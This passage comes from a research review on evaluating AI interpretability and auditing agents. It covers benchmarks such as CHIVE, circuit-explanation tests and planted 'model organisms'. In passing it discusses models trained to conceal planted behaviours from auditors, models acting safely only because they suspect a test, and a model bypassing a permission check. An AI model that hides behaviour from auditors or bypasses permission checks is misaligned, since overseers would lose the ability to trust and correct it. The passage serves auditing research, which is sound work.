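The target model first writes 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, most from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, flags unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question for recognising it. It then edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A typical investigation tries 10 to 15 edits and costs about $1.90, not counting the cost of running the target.

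In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With the inputs 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually said 2 to 9. Opus tried several edits:

| Version of the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original | 87% |
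| Inputs renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Inputs renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Inputs renamed "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Comment added to explain what the inputs do | 73% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |

Opus concluded that Gemma was relying on the inputs' names instead of the arithmetic. The evidence is good, but Karvonen and colleagues don't use such conclusions as an answer key, because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They use only measured outcomes, such as the drop in error rate from 87% to 3% when the inputs were renamed, because these remain true even if the explanation is mistaken.

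To make test questions, the researchers turned each edit into a claim that it would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They left out claims in between, so sampling error rarely produces a wrong label. The false claims are still plausible, since Opus had picked those edits as worth trying. The researchers also removed claims with vague causes, results that didn't repeat or edits that changed several things at once, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

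### Reading activations didn't improve the predictions

A separate agent, the predictor, reads the original conversation and a claim, then gives the probability that the claim is true. It can't run the edit. In some conditions, it can make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The tool is an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a set of labelled SAE features. The table gives each predictor's AUROC for telling true claims from false ones.

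| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 81.9% | 79.3% | 81.4% |
| With activation oracle | 81.0% | 78.4% | 81.0% |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 81.2% | 65.4% | 80.8% |
| With SAE features | 80.9% | 74.6% | 81.2% |

None of the tools helped, and two made Gemini much worse. The result was the same for a second target, Qwen3-8B, and for Opus with two or ten tool calls instead of five. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting each tool's prompts and settings, but this didn't help either.

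The tools did affect the predictors' answers. The natural-language autoencoder changed Opus's yes-or-no answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly towards "this edit won't matter". As a result, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

In one misleading case, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus attributed the choice to the streamer's fame and lowered its probability for the correct claim from 0.56 to 0.32.

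The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never how they were connected. The autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only predictions raised the AUROC by just 0.1 points. The predictor could already get most of this information from the conversation.

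### How far the negative result reaches

CHIVE tested only tools that read activations. It excluded steering and activation patching because changing the model's internals can come close to running the experiment that the predictor is supposed to predict. Interpretability agents can normally use these methods, so the result is weak evidence about agents that do causal interventions.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) shows what interventions can add. The researchers told two small models that the writer of a moral dilemma was in the wrong. This lowered one model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, yet its responses clearly acknowledged the suggestion in only 113 of 500 cases. The researchers used an extra trained network to identify where the influence might lie, then checked by patching the original model. Much of the influence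 passed through the wording of the question and through tokens such as line breaks and punctuation, which someone reading the response would probably ignore. But the researchers already knew that the suggestion was the cause, so they only had to find where it acted, which is easier than discovering an unknown cause.

Each behaviour in CHIVE has a cause in the prompt that someone can edit, which also suits a predictor that only reads the conversation. A commentary in *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, an online post about the study, argues that reading activations should help most when no such edit is available. For example, a model might avoid seriously harming someone only because it suspects a test. Checking this by experiment would require a convincing scenario in which the model could do serious harm, which is very hard to build. Fraser-Taliente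 and colleagues report that natural-language autoencoders revealed unspoken suspicions of this kind during an audit of Claude Opus 4.6. CHIVE provides no direct evidence about such cases, but the commentary still treats it as a fair test on which tools that read activations could have helped, and counts their failure as evidence against them.

Tools might also help investigators think of causes they hadn't considered. CHIVE doesn't measure this because the claim already names a possible cause. Karvonen and colleagues checked it separately with four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained using autoencoders. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data had paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Two older Claude models read only a description of each behaviour and guessed the cause. The right cause was among their first three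 guesses in at least 60% of attempts on every behaviour. Four cases are too few to settle whether tools help, and a person who knows the cause may find it hard to describe the behaviour without hinting at it.

The negative result matters most for claims about why a model did something. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that investigations of misbehaviour at Anthropic often depend on which parts of the context drove a model's decisions, a question much like the one in CHIVE. Suppose a tool suggests that a model thought it was allowed to bypass a permission check. This is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed the check otherwise, and CHIVE gives little reason to trust the tool on that point. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such readings as suggestive until an experiment confirms them, and reporting what the tool revealed separately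 from what anyone could learn by reading the transcript.

It remains unclear whether the activations lack the causal information or the tools fail to extract it. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) offers some evidence that better extraction is possible. Its researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own conversations in a separate "observer" role. On tests such as detecting flattery and lies, the observer averaged an AUROC of 90.7%, compared with 82.8% for an outside model reading the transcript and 79.6% for an activation oracle. The observer shares the target's weights, so it may use information unavailable to an outside reader.

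Two other models trained on the same data scored only 68.4% and 64.7%, which the researchers take as further evidence of this advantage. But both did worse than the outside model without that training, so they may just have been poor at the task. Karvonen and colleagues made a more even comparison by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how prompt edits would affect both themselves and each other. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it.

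## Does success on planted tests predict success on real networks?

Few researchers have run the same agent on both planted targets and an ordinary network. Khan and colleagues tested HyVE, their circuit-explaining agent, on both and found that its backbone models ranked differently on each. Researchers at MIT CSAIL tested MAIA, which outperformed the one-pass labeller MILAN on both. Neither group set out to measure how well an agent's score on planted targets predicts its score on an ordinary network.

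### An addition circuit in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues used a circuit that other researchers had found in Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. The circuit adds three numbers in prompts such as "12+45+30=". The model produces the answer at the last token, so attention heads in layers 15 and 16 first carry the three numbers there. One head carries the first number. Removing its output cut accuracy from 100% to 19% on 99 prompts that the model normally gets right. Another head carries the second number, and removing its output cut accuracy to 37%.

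The third number has a main carrier and two backups:

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| First backup | 98% |
| Main carrier | 75% |
| Main carrier and first backup | 41% |
| Main carrier and both backups | 12% |

An agent that removes only the second backup sees no drop in accuracy and could easily conclude that the head does nothing. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its backbone, HyVE first guessed that this head was a main carrier of the third number and predicted a large drop. When accuracy didn't change, it rejected the guess and proposed that the head was a backup. It then removed all three heads together, and the further drop supported the new hypothesis.

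The other five components are in later layers. One of them, an MLP layer, contributes to the calculation, and removing it cut accuracy to 74%. The other two MLP layers and two attention heads contribute little, though they appear to matter. When Khan and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of the model's last MLP layer, the correct answer was among the top five candidates on 57% of prompts, but removing that layer lowered accuracy by only one point. The layer raised the scores of the three original numbers almost as much as the score of the answer, so its output was only loosely related to the sum. Khan and colleagues kept these four components in the test to see whether agents would mistake a correlated signal for a cause.

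| Backbone | Description quality on planted circuits (0 to 1) | Addition circuit: correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

Gemini often made this mistake. If a component's output resembled the answer, or a head attended to a particular position, Gemini tended to report that as the component's causal role. At least three of its seven wrong descriptions were of the six components that weren't decoys, so the four decoys can't account for all its errors.

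### How much the change of order means

The gap of 0.01 between Claude and Gemini on the planted test is well within the noise, so the two were practically level. The real circuit therefore showed a large difference that the planted circuits had not shown, rather than reversing a clear ranking.

Kendall's τ, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings, shows how little three backbones can establish. It is

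τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

If the planted ranking uses description quality, only one of the three pairs, Claude and GPT-5.4, keeps its order on the addition circuit, so τ is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33. If it uses role tags, which rank Claude first, Gemini second and GPT-5.4 last, two pairs keep their order and τ is +0.33. None of the four scores that Khan and colleagues reported for the planted circuits matches the addition circuit's order of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini.

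On the addition circuit, Claude scored eight out of ten and Gemini scored one. If the ten components were independent tests, a gap this wide would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But they all belong to one circuit, and the same mistake can spoil many descriptions in a single run, so they may not be independent. Claude's lead over GPT-5.4, eight to six, is very weak evidence of a difference even if the components are independent.

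A plausible reason the planted circuits hid Gemini's weakness is that every component the agents had to explain there had a function, so an agent that treated any strong signal as evidence of a function would seldom be penalized. InterpBench's training also requires the output to change fully when a working component's activation changes, which makes backup components unlikely.

The absolute scores on the addition circuit and the planted tests aren't comparable. Three people marked the descriptions of the addition circuit by majority vote, whereas judge models marked those for the planted tests. Khan and colleagues also wrote the reference answers for the addition circuit from their own interventions. Memory probably didn't help the agents much, because the paper describing the circuit appeared after the backbone models' reported training cutoff.

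### MAIA kept its lead over MILAN

MIT CSAIL tested MAIA on 100 real neurons from each of three vision models. As in the earlier tool comparison, the score was the difference between a neuron's average activation on matching pictures and its average activation on neutral ones.

| Vision model | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1.57 | 2.17 | 2.81 |
| DINO | 1.35 | 2.15 | 3.30 |
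| CLIP | 1.05 | 1.66 | 1.40 |

(The DINO row uses averages recalculated from the results for each layer, because some of the published averages don't match them.)

MAIA beat MILAN on all three models, as it had on the artificial neurons. The experts, who described only a quarter of the neurons, did better than MAIA on two models and worse on one, after roughly tying with it on the artificial neurons. So the planted test predicted the large difference between MAIA and MILAN but was little help in predicting the small one between MAIA and the experts.

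In ResNet-152, almost all of MAIA's lead comes from the last group of layers, where its gap was 5.36 and MILAN's was 3.37. In the four earlier groups, the two differed by 0.1 at most. MIT CSAIL regards neurons in later layers as more interpretable, and these are probably the ones most like an artificial neuron for "dog" or "tractor". In the two earliest groups of CLIP layers, even the experts' descriptions failed, as pictures that should have activated the neurons activated them less than the neutral pictures did.

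MAIA's success therefore seems to have carried over mainly to real neurons that resemble the planted ones, but someone studying an unfamiliar neuron can't tell in advance whether it resembles them.

### What planted targets leave out

The early CLIP neurons may have no short description. A planted target almost always has one, so an agent tested only on planted targets has no reason to learn when to report that it found no simple answer.

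Planted mechanisms are also small. The circuits in AgenticInterpBench average just under two components, while the published indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small has 26 attention heads. With two components, an agent can study each one separately and still understand the whole. That approach fails in the addition circuit, where one head's role depends on whether two others are working.

A target's behaviour may also reveal the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues trained AuditBench's models not to confess because they consider a model that confesses freely a poor stand-in for one that conceals its behaviour. But a model can reveal a planted behaviour without confessing to it. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases in copies of Llama-3.1-8B that answered medical questions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients or more aggressive treatment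 for young ones. The researchers never trained the models to explain their choices, but some mentioned the bias when asked to reason step by step.

How often a model talked openly about its bias correlated at 0.79 with how well an auditing agent identified that bias from conversation alone. Much of the agent's success therefore depended on the target's openness. A naturally biased model might be more or less open, and scores on planted biases don't measure this.

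### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a planted behaviour unusually easy to see inside a model, even while the model is doing something unrelated. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through models before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions *j*, they calculated

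*δ*ⱼ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before).

The differences revealed the planted behaviour even though the texts were unrelated to it. For example, one model had learned to express a love of cats. When the researchers added its *δ* to its activations and prompted it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its output included "a cozy cat coffee".

They then asked an agent built on GPT-5 to work out what 33 models had learned in fine-tuning. It identified the broad subject or behaviour in 91% of cases when given the activation differences and five prompts to try on the models. It scored 82% with the activation differences and no prompts, and 39% with 50 prompts but no activation differences.

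Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind. An agent could therefore do very well on narrowly trained targets using a method that finds almost nothing in a broadly trained model. The method also needs a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, which an auditor may not have.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its training error by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along *δ* with the original model's values. All three models they tried became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

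To fix this, they mixed unrelated text into the training data. When half the data was unrelated text, none of their agents averaged above 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 meant naming the right subject. The mixing sometimes made models learn the planted facts less well.

### One behaviour, seven ways of planting it

The remedy was less dependable than it looked. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless behaviours, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion. They adjusted the training so that each behaviour appeared about equally often in the models' answers, whichever method had planted it. Then they tried to detect each behaviour with activation oracles, steering and two forms of logit lens.

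In eight comparisons using oracles, mixing in unrelated data made detection clearly harder in two, clearly easier in two, and had little effect in four. The ranking of training methods by how hard they made detection also changed between behaviours, and often between base models. Szablewski and colleagues tried changing the order of the training data for one behaviour and it made little difference, so the variation probably isn't just luck.

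The most realistic of the seven methods altered part of a model's original training data, so that the model learned the behaviour along with everything else. These models were usually among the hardest to interpret. Another method, which needed far fewer resources, trained a clean model on answers from a model with the planted behaviour. Oracles identified the behaviour in 16% of attempts on models trained this way, compared with 41% on models trained on the behaviour directly.

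These experiments used fixed procedures, not agents that choose their own experiments. But AuditBench found a similar dependence with an agent, whose success varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour. An agent's score on targets built by one method may therefore depend as much on that method as on the agent's ability.

More realism doesn't always make a target harder to interpret, either. Wang and colleagues studied how fine-tuning damages a model's other abilities. They retrained 80 of Pando's models, which had learned a hidden decision rule by copying target answers, using direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The original Pando models had kept about 86% of the base model's score for general conversation but only 47% of its score for how natural their reasoning looked. Retraining restored much of the loss, and the logit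 lens tended to become a better guide to the hidden rule where general ability recovered most. The logit lens may therefore have done poorly in Pando partly because the models were damaged.

The direction of the correlation varied among the medical models. Those with the racial bias showed more signs of it in a variant of the logit lens when their medical accuracy was higher (a correlation of 0.49), but those with a gender bias showed fewer signs when they conversed better (−0.40). Subtracting a fixed number of points from a planted test's score therefore wouldn't correct for a lack of realism.

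### The answer key needs testing too

When researchers train a model realistically to contain a mechanism, they can't be sure that it learned the algorithm they expected. They can force it to learn that algorithm, but then the training method, or the algorithm itself, may not resemble anything in an ordinary network.

InterpBench takes the second approach and checks the result by swapping activations. Tan, Maynard and colleagues found that the method often fails on new programs, so these checks matter. Failures that change a model's behaviour are easy to catch. A model that behaves correctly but does part of the computation outside its assigned components is a bigger problem, because an agent that describes it accurately will lose marks.

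This is a good reason not to assume that a rising score on such a testbed means agents understand circuits better. They may instead have learned what InterpBench circuits are usually like.

### Why a failure can still count

Schwettmann and colleagues describe FIND as a test of "necessary, but not sufficient" capabilities, and regard useful insights into real models as the final test. On this view, failing FIND is more informative than passing it. If GPT-4 could misread clean outputs from the tanh function, it would probably not have found a real neuron's noisier responses easier to interpret.

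Failure on a planted test is a sound reason to expect failure on a real network as long as the real task needs the same skill. Almost every task requires reading numbers correctly, but an agent that can't write exact code for a function that reverses a word and replaces a letter might still describe neurons in a language model well. An agent may also fail on new planted circuits but succeed on a famous real one because it remembers the published analysis.

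Researchers can also make planted targets more realistic by degrees and see where an agent starts to fail. Wang and colleagues did this by blending a planted model's weights with the original model's:

*W* = (1 − *q*) × *W*(original) + *q* × *W*(planted).

At *q* = 1 the model has the full planted change, and at *q* = 0 it is the original model. In one model biased about patients' age, the bias was as strong at *q* = 0.8 as at 1, and fell below the researchers' threshold at 0.6. As *q* fell, medical accuracy recovered from 82% to 97% of the original model's. Testing models with progressively lower *q* removes one kind of artificiality while keeping the same known answer, though Wang and colleagues warn that their measures are only proxies for realism and that people could over-optimise for them.

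### A study that would settle it

No published study seems to have correlated agents' scores on planted targets with their scores on real ones. Wang and colleagues come closest, with 163 medical models, but they compared many targets using one auditing agent, and measuring that correlation requires many agents.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) is one partial precedent, though it works in the opposite direction. It takes scores that researchers use to judge sparse autoencoders on real models and checks them on a synthetic model with 16,384 known features, where the autoencoders' true quality can be computed. It had to leave out scores for written explanations because they need real text.

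Outside interpretability, *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compared machine-written and human-written questions as tests of systems that look up documents before answering. The two sets largely agreed on which retrieval settings worked best, but not on which language model did. If the same holds for interpretability agents, planted tests might be reasonably good for comparing tools and scaffolds but poor for comparing backbone models. HyVE and MAIA fit this pattern, but two cases are too few to establish it.

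The study would therefore need to vary backbones and scaffolds separately, and use far more than three agents. A correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.37 to 0.87 with 20 agents, and 0.52 to 0.82 with 50. The study should also include weak agents. Khan and colleagues saved effort by dropping Qwen from the addition circuit because it had done badly on the planted ones, but this removed the backbone with the clearest prediction to check.

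Each agent would answer the same kind of question about targets at several levels of realism, such as compiled circuits, retrained circuits and models that learned a behaviour during their original training. The real targets should include backup components, components that do nothing, and cases where "no simple description" is the right answer. One team would establish the answers by causal intervention before seeing any agent's report, and a second team would repeat the work independently. The answers would stay unpublished until the agents had finished, so that no agent could have memorised them.

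Noise in the scores would make the two rankings look less alike than they are. A standard approximation is

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(*R*₁ × *R*₂),

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores, meaning how closely each would agree with a repeat of itself. If the true correlation is 0.8 and both reliabilities are 0.7, the study would observe only 0.56. *BenchBrowser* (2026), which checks whether tests of the same skill rank language models alike, handles this by first measuring how well a test's ranking agrees with the ranking from a smaller part of the same test. Two planted testbeds that barely agree with themselves can't be expected to agree with a real one.

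The study would also need each backbone's score on an unrelated test, such as general coding. Stronger models tend to do better at everything, so scores on planted tests and real networks could rise together even if the planted test measured nothing specific to interpretability. The planted score is useful only if it predicts performance on real networks better than the coding score does.

Running 20 agents on all 84 planted circuits would cost roughly $1,700, at HyVE's average of about $1 per circuit across the three commercial backbones. Establishing the correct answers for components of real networks would be much more expensive. For the addition circuit alone, Khan and colleagues had to combine attention patterns, ablations, patching and the logit lens to determine the roles of ten components, and a study with a few hundred components would need that work done twice.
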